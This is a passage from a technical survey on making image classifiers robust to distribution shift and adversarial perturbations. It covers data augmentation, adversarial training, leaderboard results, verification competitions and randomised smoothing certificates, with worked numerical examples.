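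The second theorem states that the sharpest zero-loss model for the augmented data is at least as flat as the sharpest one for the original data. If a model has zero loss everywhere within γ of each training image, then by the first theorem its loss also stays at zero under small changes to its weights, so the minimum is flat. But the sharpest zero-loss model for the original data is an extreme case, a network that is right at the training images and wrong everywhere else. Ordinary training may well find a flatter one, and the theorem does not compare the models that training produces.

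The third theorem bounds the error under Q:

err_Q < training loss on augmented data + TV(P, Q) + max over k of √( (vₖ ln(N/vₖ) + ln(M/δ)) / N )

TV is total variation and N is the number of training examples. The bound divides the space of possible weights into M regions, and vₖ is the VC dimension of region k. M is the diameter of the space divided by a radius proportional to γ, rounded up and then raised to the power of the number of weights. A larger γ gives fewer regions and so a smaller bound.

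Augmentation does not reduce the total variation, because that term compares Q with the original P, not with the augmented distribution. If a corruption such as fog alters every image so much that none of the results could have come from P, the total variation is 1 and the bound exceeds 100% however the model was trained.

The last term is also too large. Even if the space of weights is only slightly wider than one region, M is 2 to the power of the number of weights. With ResNet18's 11 million weights and 50,000 examples, the term is at least 12, or 1,200 percentage points. Yoo and Yoon used a smaller network on CIFAR, WideResNet-40-2, but its roughly 2.2 million weights still give at least 550 points. The augmented copies can't be counted as extra examples, because copies of one image are not independent draws. Doubling γ helps very little. If the diameter is 1,000 times the radius, it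 lowers the term for ResNet18 from about 39 to 37.

The theorems therefore suggest a mechanism but guarantee nothing for these networks. To test the mechanism, Yoo and Yoon measured how often each method produces an image close to the original and compared this with the trained networks' errors. The last column below gives the error when an attacker chooses a small change to every pixel.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Augmented images within 0.1 of the original | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error under worst-case pixel changes |
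|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 30.5% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 2.05% | 15.2% | 99.1% |
| RandAugment | 0.65% | 19.7% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 0.15% | 10.6% | 99.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.00% | 31.9% | 100.0% |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 30.5% | 100.0% |

The three methods that produce some nearby images greatly reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C, and the two that produce almost none did not. DeepAugment does produce nearby images on ImageNet, where it cut the error on ImageNet-C from 69.4% to 56.7%. The difference between DeepAugment's results on the two datasets is the best evidence for the theory.

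Other results fit less well. PixMix had the lowest error on CIFAR-10-C but produced far fewer nearby images than AugMix. On ImageNet, AugMix produced slightly more nearby images than DeepAugment but lowered the error by only 0.03 points. The paper also uses very different thresholds for "nearby", at most 0.5 on CIFAR but 20 to 50 on ImageNet and tinyImageNet. A tinyImageNet image has four times as many pixels as a CIFAR image, which would justify only doubling the threshold if pixel values are on the same scale.

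The share of nearby images is also a poor test of the condition, which requires the augmentation to reach every point around the original in all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix each have only a few adjustable quantities, such as strengths and blending weights, so their outputs form a thin subset of that space and none strictly meets the condition. RandAugment's share rises only from 0.64% to 0.65% between distances of 0.01 and 0.1, which suggests that most of these images are almost unaltered copies. Gaussian noise does meet the condition, but with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value it moves a CIFAR image by about 0.55, so almost none of its outputs lie within even 0.5 of the original.

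The gains on corruptions did not carry over to worst-case pixel changes, where the error was above 98% for every method. When Yoo and Yoon added AugMix to adversarial training, the error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 24.1% to 15.4%, but the error under worst-case pixel changes rose from 94.6% to 98.4%.

### Resemblance to the test corruptions

A simpler explanation is that augmentation helps when the altered images resemble the test images. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on one kind of distortion became very good at that kind but often remained poor at others, even when two kinds of noise looked alike to people. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found in 2021 that the gains from an augmentation depend on how similar its effects are to the corruptions in the test. They built a second benchmark from corruptions chosen to be unlike those in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Yoo and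 Yoon tested their CIFAR networks on both sets of corruptions, with these errors:

| Training | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5% | 31.4% | 59.0% | 62.4% |
| AugMix | 15.2% | 20.3% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| RandAugment | 19.7% | 20.6% | 46.6% | 48.3% |
| PixMix | 10.6% | 14.6% | 35.2% | 40.2% |

AugMix reduced the CIFAR-10 error by 15.3 points on the standard corruptions and by 11.1 on the dissimilar ones. Its lead of about 4 points over RandAugment on the standard corruptions almost disappeared on the dissimilar ones in both datasets, so comparing the two on the standard benchmark alone would overestimate the difference. Still, AugMix kept most of its improvement, and PixMix remained well ahead. Rusak and colleagues also showed in 2020 that training with carefully tuned random noise improves accuracy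 on many corruptions other than noise. A test corruption can therefore resemble the training transformations even if the program that produces it was not used in training. For example, noise and blur both destroy fine detail, so a model that relies less on fine detail may cope better with both.

The figures for the dissimilar corruptions need some caution, because Yoo and Yoon's 2025 preprint gave much lower errors of 8.1% for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% for PixMix. The later, higher figures are more plausible, since comparable networks misclassify about 5% of even uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images.

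The preprint also tested the methods on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. StyleAug, which produces no nearby images, had the highest accuracy there, 83.7% compared with 79.8% for ordinary training. This would be expected if resemblance matters, because StyleAug changes an image's style. But on OfficeHome, whose images also differ in style, StyleAug lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 64.5%. A description such as "changes of style" is evidently too vague a basis for predicting whether an augmentation will help.

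A hospital can check resemblance more directly if it scans some patients on both the old and the new machine. It can apply the proposed alteration to the old scans and train a classifier to tell the results from the new scans. If the classifier succeeds easily, the alteration misses some difference between the machines. If the classifier fails, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed.

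### Adding a gradient penalty

Hu and colleagues' method, DRO-Augment, combines data augmentation with the gradient penalty from Wasserstein DRO. It applies an augmentation such as AugMix to each training batch, then adds the penalty, with strength ρ, to the average loss on the altered images. The augmentation makes large changes of kinds the developer has chosen, and the penalty discourages steep rises in loss around each altered image.

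On CIFAR-10-C, the penalty raised average accuracy from 87.1% to 88.2% with AugMix and from 79.7% to 81.2% with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Most of the benefit came from the augmentation. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.2% with the penalty alone, to 61.3% with augmentation alone, and to 62.9% with both.

The penalty made more difference under attack. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, adding the penalty to AugMix raised accuracy from 25.0% to 30.9% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and from 52.6% to 58.9% on MNIST (handwritten digits). The ordinary network is a poor baseline for the MNIST results because its accuracy was 9.74% at every strength of attack. A network that labels every image "8" would get the same score, since 974 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are eights.

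Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained network's worst-case loss can exceed that of the best smooth function. The bound contains a term proportional to ρ² that does not shrink with more data. It also requires the best function to be smooth to an order above half the number of input dimensions, which means above 1,536 for a CIFAR image. The theorem covers training with the gradient penalty but not the augmentation step, so the combined method has no corresponding guarantee.

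### Generated images

Some changes are hard to program. For example, a photograph of the front of a chair does not contain the information needed to show its back. Zhu addresses such cases by learning a translation between datasets, so that a model can learn a change from examples in one dataset and apply it to another. Other developers produce new training images with diffusion models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Yoo and Yoon cite 2024 work in which this improved performance on several vision tasks.

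A generator trained on many other images can add information that is missing from the developer's own data. If those images included scans from the new machine, the generator's output may cover part of Q that no rotation or contrast change would reach. But the theorem of Montasser and colleagues requires a stated list of transformations, so it does not apply unless the developer can describe the generator's possible outputs as such a list.

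A generator may also alter the feature that determines the label, for instance by smoothing away a small tumour. Developers can check for this in a random sample of generated scans. If a radiologist examines 300 of them and finds every label correct, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of the generator's labels are wrong, assuming the radiologist makes no mistakes. This check does not test whether the generated images resemble those at the deployment site.

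## Using adversarial training: worst-case changes to the examples

Data augmentation samples its alterations at random, so it can miss the ones that do most harm. Yoo and Yoon's augmented networks still misclassified over 98% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker chose the change to each pixel. Adversarial training puts such an attacker inside the training loop:

minimise over h in H: E_P[ the maximum over permitted changes δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

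For CIFAR-10, the usual limit on the change to each pixel value is 8/255 of the range, about 3%. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution Q produced by altering examples from P within this limit and keeping their labels. For any such Q, the model's error is at most its worst-case error, which is the probability that an example drawn from P can be changed within the limit so that the model misclassifies it. Unlike in a Wasserstein ball, the limit applies to each example separately.

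### Projected gradient training

The outer minimisation is ordinary training. The inner maximisation needs a search, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made popular in 2018. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use for CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

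1. Add a small random change to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Raise each value by 2/255 if its gradient is positive and lower it by 2/255 if its gradient is negative.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255. This is the projection.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

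The ten rounds make each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

For a linear model, this search finds the true maximum, because the best change moves each pixel as far as possible in the direction given by the sign of its weight.

A deep network's loss can have many local maxima within the permitted range of changes to an example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds one near its starting point and may miss a higher one.

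Training also has to stop at the right time. When a ResNet-18 is trained with PGD in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), its accuracy on test images under attack peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then drops as training continues, which researchers call robust overfitting.

### What surviving an attack proves

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy (the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change), whereas a guarantee requires a lower bound.

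The two can differ greatly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the ten rounds with a single full-size step. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained this way with a limit of 4/255 kept 61.6% accuracy under a strong set of attacks. With a limit of 8/255, they were 84.9% accurate on unaltered images but 0% accurate under the same attacks, because they had learned to resist only single-step attacks. Even a method designed to avoid this failure scored 51.3% against 50 rounds of PGD but 42.4% against the stronger attacks.

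These stronger attacks come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Three use the network's gradients, and the fourth uses only its outputs, so it can work against defences that merely make the gradients uninformative. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on every model it lists. It restricts the kinds of model it accepts because a standard attack can badly overestimate the robustness of some designs. It also invites attacks tailored to particular models and lists the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy, whichever attack produced it.

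By late 2020 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 46 entries. A network trained in the ordinary way was 94.78% accurate on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack. Madry and colleagues' model was 44.04% accurate under attack, and the best entry was 65.87% accurate. Four published defences scored below 2%, including one at 0.00%.

### The current best result

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest accuracy under attack on this leaderboard was 75.28% as of July 2026. The model that achieved it dates from 2024, as the newest entries on the leaderboard generally do. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published a month before Bunzel's paper, ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first, with 73.71%.

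The 75.28% model adds an operation before each activation function of an adversarially trained network. According to *MeanSparse* (2024), this operation removes small variations of a feature around its average, so an attacker can no longer exploit them. It also removes the gradient there, which makes gradient-based attacks less informative, so the 1.6-point gain warrants more caution than a gain from training alone.

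Of the 10,000 test images, the model misclassifies 640 without any attack, and the attacks fool it on a further 1,832. Its worst-case error on these images is at least 24.7%, but the test gives no upper bound. If researchers had not already used these images to develop defences, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee, with 95% confidence, an accuracy of at least about 74.1% under the same attacks on new images from the same source. But they have used them for years, and the guarantee would not cover other attacks.

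To estimate how far adversarial training could raise accuracy under attack, Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a curve to the results. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current chips. The prediction extrapolates across many orders of magnitude, but a second result supports it. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the team's best model. Judging by their answers, 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some showed a convincing object of another class. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%.

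The panel of three colleagues was small and not very independent, but its finding matters because the guarantee assumes that a permitted change never alters the correct label. This seems to be false for around 7% of the test images at 8/255, so a model that labels the changed images as people do would be marked wrong. Leaving those images out raises the team's own score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

### A worst case that can be computed

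Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, change the inner problem so that the search provably finds the maximum. They drop the fixed limit and charge the attacker for distance. Moving an example from z₀ to z costs c(z, z₀), usually the squared distance, and γ is the price per unit of cost. The penalised surrogate of the loss is

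φ(z₀) = the maximum over z of [ ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z₀) ]

From this definition, ℓ(z) ≤ φ(z₀) + γ c(z, z₀) for every z. Suppose that moving examples at an average cost of at most ρ turns P into Q. Averaging both sides gives

average loss on Q ≤ average of φ on P + γρ

This holds for any γ, and Sinha and colleagues show that the γ that minimises the right-hand side gives the exact worst case over the Wasserstein ball. When the cost is squared distance, ρ is an average squared distance, so ρ = 0.01 corresponds to a typical movement of 0.1.

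The surrogate is easy to compute if the loss is smooth and the price is high. Smooth means that the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the loss can curve upwards only so fast. The penalty γ(z − z₀)² curves the objective downwards at a rate of 2γ. Once 2γ exceeds L, the downward curve wins everywhere, and the objective has a single peak that gradient ascent reaches quickly. (The paper scales the cost differently and states the condition as γ > L.)

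Take a single example at z₀ = 1 with loss z²/2, cost (z − 1)² and γ = 2. The loss is 0.5 before any movement. The attacker maximises

z²/2 − 2(z − 1)²

The slope of this expression is z − 4(z − 1), which is zero at z = 4/3, so the surrogate is 8/9 − 2/9 = 0.667. The attacker has moved the example by 1/3, a squared distance of 1/9. At ρ = 1/9 the certified loss is 0.667 + 2/9 = 0.889. This equals the loss at 4/3, so no smaller bound would be valid.

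Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.2 moves from 1 to 1.2, 1.28 and 1.312, covering 60% of the remaining distance at each step. With the same γ, the certificate is valid at other radii but looser. At ρ = 0.04 the certificate is 0.747, compared with a true worst case of 0.72, and at ρ = 1 it is 2.67, compared with 2. If γ falls below 0.5, the loss grows faster than the cost and the surrogate is infinite.

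Training alternates between moving each example to its worst point by gradient ascent and updating the model on the moved example. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, similar to PGD. The network also needs smooth activation functions. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, and finding the worst case for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Sinha and colleagues instead use ELU, whose slope has no jump.

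### How much the certificate certifies

The calculation so far treats P as known. With n training examples, the theorem adds an error term, and then the bound holds with high probability for all models, radii and prices at once:

worst-case loss around P ≤ γρ + average of φ on the training examples + error term

For a model with d parameters trained on n examples, the error term includes a factor of order √(d/n). With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, this factor is about 4, and it is then multiplied by constants that depend on the size and steepness of the loss. Sinha and colleagues concede that their bounds "may be too large" for practical use in security-critical applications, and their plots comparing the certificate with measured losses omit the error term.

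Held-out data can avoid this problem. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, so does the surrogate. A developer who fixes the model and γ in advance can then apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average surrogate on 10,000 new examples, with a margin of 0.012M. This works only if the computed surrogates are the true maxima.

The MNIST experiment used a small convolutional network with ELU activations, trained on handwritten digits. The concavity condition held for 98% of the training data at the chosen γ. For the other 2%, gradient ascent may have stopped at a lower peak, which would make the computed bound too small. If the loss is capped at M, these examples could add up to 0.02M to the average. The paper's suggested check, computing the curvature at each training example, is only approximate, because the objective has to curve downwards along the attacker's whole path.

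All five methods in the comparison, including ordinary training, classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. Sinha and colleagues' network withstood small PGD attacks better than the others. Large attacks require a small γ, for which the theory no longer applies, and against these attacks the method did worse than the others.

As with the hinge loss, a bound on the average logistic loss bounds the error rate. A misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so a certified bound of 0.1 on the average loss guarantees an error rate of at most about 14% for every distribution in the ball. Proving that a particular input keeps its label requires verification or randomised smoothing.

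### Other kinds of attack

A model trained against changes of 8/255 per pixel may face an attacker who makes a different change. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10 and tested it. From the third row of this table onward, the attacker may use either the listed change or the one from training.

| Change to the test images | Accuracy after PGD training | With variation regularisation |
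|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Up to 8/255 per pixel, as in training | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| Up to 12/255 per pixel | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| Any change with a Euclidean length of up to 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Recolouring | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| Whichever of these is worst | 2.5% | 12.6% |

Recolouring did no extra damage, but warping removed nearly all of the protection. A slight warp moves the edges in an image, which changes some pixels by far more than 8/255 although the image looks almost the same.

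The right-hand column comes from a theorem about features. Let the variation of a network over a set of changes be the largest distance between the features of any two altered versions of an image, averaged over images. Every version's features lie within this distance of the original's. So if the loss changes by at most K per unit of feature distance, going from the training attack to a wider attack raises the worst-case loss by at most

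K × (variation over the wider set of changes)

Because the developer doesn't know the wider set of changes, variation regularisation penalises variation over the changes used in training, in the hope that variation over the wider set rises and falls with it. Dai and colleagues prove that it does for linear features under certain conditions, when both sets limit the size of the change in some norm. For ResNet-18 they could only measure the relationship, using 315 saved versions of their models for each training attack. Doubling the per-pixel limit to 16/255 multiplied the variation by at most 1.72. But for models trained against small Euclidean changes, also allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel multiplied it by up to 16. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and that nobody knows whether such a relationship holds for neural networks in general.

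Variation regularisation lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points here, and the model still misclassified seven images in eight under the worst attack. It worked better with perceptual adversarial training, which limits changes by a learned measure of how different two images look. Adding the regularisation raised accuracy against the worst of four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%.

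The problem persists in more recent work. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench under several measures of the size of a change and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

### Corruptions and natural shifts

A model's inputs can change without an attack. Brightening a scan by even 10% of the pixel range takes it outside the set of inputs that PGD training prepares the model for, so only experiments can show whether the training helps under such a shift.

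Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that both adversarial training and training with random noise made image classifiers more accurate under noise and most kinds of blur, but less accurate under fog and changes of contrast. They explained this by spatial frequency. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so a model trained in either way relies less on fine detail and more on the broad pattern of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes disturb. Averaging over corruptions hides this difference. In Yoo and Yoon's tests, adversarial training lowered the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but by less than AugMix did with a fraction of the computation.

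Adversarial training may make a model more vulnerable to some natural shifts. A change of 3% per pixel can wipe out a faint texture but cannot turn a lake into a forest. In Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the label, adversarial training may therefore push a model to rely on the background, because an attacker can't alter it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (Zou and Liu, 2023) cites two studies which found that adversarial training does increase reliance on such spurious features, and another which found that adversarially trained models do not generalise better to new domains unless developers fine-tune them there.

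Training a model for new domains doesn't protect it against adversarial attacks either. Zou and Liu attacked networks trained with seven methods, most of them designed for new domains. On four of the five datasets, accuracy under PGD attack was 3% or less for every method. On PACS, for example, it was 0.3% with ordinary training and 1.5% with the best method. A hospital that needs a model to cope with both new scanners and deliberate tampering has to train and test it for each.

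An evaluation also has to test attacks and distribution shift together. OODRobustBench, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024, attacks several hundred adversarially trained models on both shifted data and the usual test images. Robustness dropped sharply under shift. Robustness on the shifted images generally rose with robustness on the usual ones, in a nearly linear relationship, which Li and colleagues used to predict that existing methods were unlikely to reach high robustness under shift. Progress on the standard leaderboard therefore carries over only in part. Similarly, Zou and Liu's theoretical bound on the error under attack in a new domain contains a term for the distance between that domain and the nearest mixture of the training domains, and no choice of model reduces this term.

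### Go programs that trained against their attackers

In image classification, failures of adversarial training can be attributed to the arbitrary limit of 8/255 on pixel changes or to images that no longer fit their labels. Neither explanation applies to Go, because the rules define which moves an opponent may make and who has won. The Go programs are also far stronger than any human player.

Even so, earlier research had found that a specially trained adversary could beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The adversary, a poor player by ordinary standards, got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

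Tseng and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first trained KataGo on hand-constructed positions like those the attack produces. The second repeatedly trained an adversary against the current program, then trained the program against that adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. Some of the defended programs could handle the known attacks. None withstood a new adversary trained specifically against it, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

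The programs apparently learned to recognise particular versions of the attack. A person who understood why the ring was in danger would recognise the variations too. The test that matters for a claim of robustness is therefore a new attack, developed after training by someone with access to the finished system, though even that test can only lower the upper bound on robustness.

### The cost in accuracy

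Adversarially trained models are usually less accurate on unaltered inputs. Papers on robustness seldom report the size of this loss, so Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, both with a per-pixel limit of 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody has published a result for an ordinary model with the same one. The leading CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model of any architecture.

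Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of unaltered images and no attacked ones, while the robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of inputs are attacked. However, a mistake on an attacked input may do far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

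Researchers disagree about whether more data would remove this loss of accuracy on unaltered data. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the loss can be unavoidable. In a version of their example, one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.05 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy. But an attacker who may change each feature by 0.1 can shift the mean of every weak feature to 0.05 in the opposite direction. They prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data then has at most 19% under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More data cannot help in this example, because the theorem applies even when the distribution is known.

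Photographs may not be like this. People recognise a slightly altered photograph of a cat as easily as the original, so at least for most images a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie much farther apart than the attacks can move them. If so, the loss of accuracy comes from limited data or imperfect training, and either could improve.

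The leaderboard results give this second view some support. When Gowal and colleagues added extra training images in 2020 and kept the architecture the same, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 91.1% on unaltered images and from 57.1% to 65.9% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic, and reached 93.7% on unaltered images and 73.7% under attack. Accuracy is much lower without such resources. For an established method, *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 81.1% on unaltered images and 50.1% under attack on a small CIFAR-10 network, and 54.1% and 25.2% on CIFAR-100.

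These results don't settle the dispute, because an ordinary model might also improve with the same extra images, and Bunzel's ordinary baselines were mostly trained without them. Theory doesn't settle it either, since Chen and colleagues proved in 2020 that in some simple models, more data widens the gap in test error between robust and ordinary training. So far, extra data has clearly reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but none of the 186 models is as accurate as the best ordinary model on its dataset.

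## Computing a certificate for a trained model

A certificate can give a lower limit on a model's robust accuracy, which attacks cannot. Bound propagation computes this limit from the network's weights, and randomised smoothing computes it from the network's predictions on many noisy copies of each input.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with the range of values each input may take. It then computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. If the output's range lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold, no permitted change to the input can alter the label.

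Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, u and v:

u = max(0, x + 1)
v = max(0, x)
output = u − v − 0.25

A positive output means "cancer". At x = 0 the output is 0.75. Suppose x may change by up to 0.5 in either direction.

The simplest method tracks an interval for each neuron. Here u lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and v between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at least 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.25. This bound does not rule out a change of label. The calculation combines the smallest u with the largest v, but u is smallest at x = −0.5 and v is largest at x = 0.5, so no single input gives both values.

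Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the formulas. Over the whole range u equals x + 1, and v never exceeds the straight line between its values at the two ends, 0.5x + 0.25. The output is therefore at least

(x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.25) − 0.25 = 0.5x + 0.5

which is never below 0.25. This proves that the label stays "cancer".

A verifier can also split the range at x = 0, where v switches on. Below 0, v is zero and u is at least 0.5. Above 0, v is at most 0.5 and u is at least 1. The output is at least 0.25 in both cases, so after the split even plain intervals are enough for a proof. But each neuron that may be on or off can double the number of cases, and 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Leading verifiers therefore use linear bounds first and split only where these are too loose.

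### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The tool must prove that the property holds for every input in the set or find an input that violates it.

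The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that used an attack and linear bounds but no splitting found 544 proofs, though it was entered in fewer benchmarks.

The largest network in the contest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Size is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model provably labels correctly under every permitted change, is more informative. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for convolutional networks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

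| Network and limit per pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The developers trained these networks with a method designed to make proofs easier. At 8/255, the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard scores much higher, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. The 75.28% is an upper limit on that model's robust accuracy, whereas CNN-7's 35.49% is a proven lower limit on these images. For the wide network at 2/255, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% because some cases are undecided.

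These proofs also depend on the verifier's code being correct. Since the right answer to most problems is unknown, the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. By this standard, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with limited precision, so a result very close to the threshold may depend on how the software running the network rounds numbers. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

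### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. Let p be the winning label's share of the vote over all possible noise. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p is above ½, the label stays the same under any change to the image with a Euclidean length below

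radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A standard normal variable is below 2.33 with probability 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

If an image moves by a distance t, its noisy copies move with it, and some may get a different label. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for a given p, the winning label loses the most votes when the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, with that label on one side and another label on the other. The winning label's share of the vote then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which reaches one half when t equals the radius.

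With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. This is a small change when spread over a whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they all change by the same amount, the certificate covers a change of up to 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three quarters of one grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The certificate also covers changing a single value from 0 to 1.

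Nobody can compute p exactly, so it has to come from a sample:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies to find the leading label.
2. Draw a fresh, larger batch and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p from the count, and use it in the formula in place of p.

The second batch has to be new because the first was used to choose the label. If every copy in the second batch gets that label, 688 copies are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. The radius grows slowly as copies are added. At σ = 0.5, it is about 1.9 when all of 100,000 copies get the label, and about 2.2 when all of a million do. More noise gives a larger radius for the same label counts, but it also hides more of the image, so the original classifier makes more mistakes.

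Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks too large for bound propagation. Its certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and holds with a stated confidence. In use, the system estimates the vote from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, so it may occasionally return a different class from the smoothed classifier.

A certificate of this kind guarantees that the model's label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the model misclassifies an image, an altered version may keep the same wrong label. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only certified images that the model labels correctly, which requires labelled test data.

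### From single inputs to a distribution

Suppose the model's label is correct and has a certificate of radius 1 for 80% of the examples drawn from the training distribution P. At the deployment site, inputs have moved by 0.1 on average and kept their labels. Some may have moved beyond the radius.

Markov's inequality limits how many can have done so. If a share s of the inputs moved by at least 1, those inputs alone contribute at least s × 1 to the average. The average is 0.1, so s is at most 10%. The model can err on a moved example only if

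- the original example was among the 20% without a correct, certified label, or
- the example moved by at least 1, which happens to at most 10%.

The error on the deployment distribution Q is therefore at most 20% + 10% = 30%. In general, if a share c of examples has a correct label with a certificate of radius r, and the average movement is m,

err_Q(h) ≤ (1 − c) + m/r

If no input can move as far as r, the second term is zero. For instance, the 35.49% in the table means that CNN-7's error on the test images is at most 64.51% under any shift that changes each pixel value by no more than 8/255.

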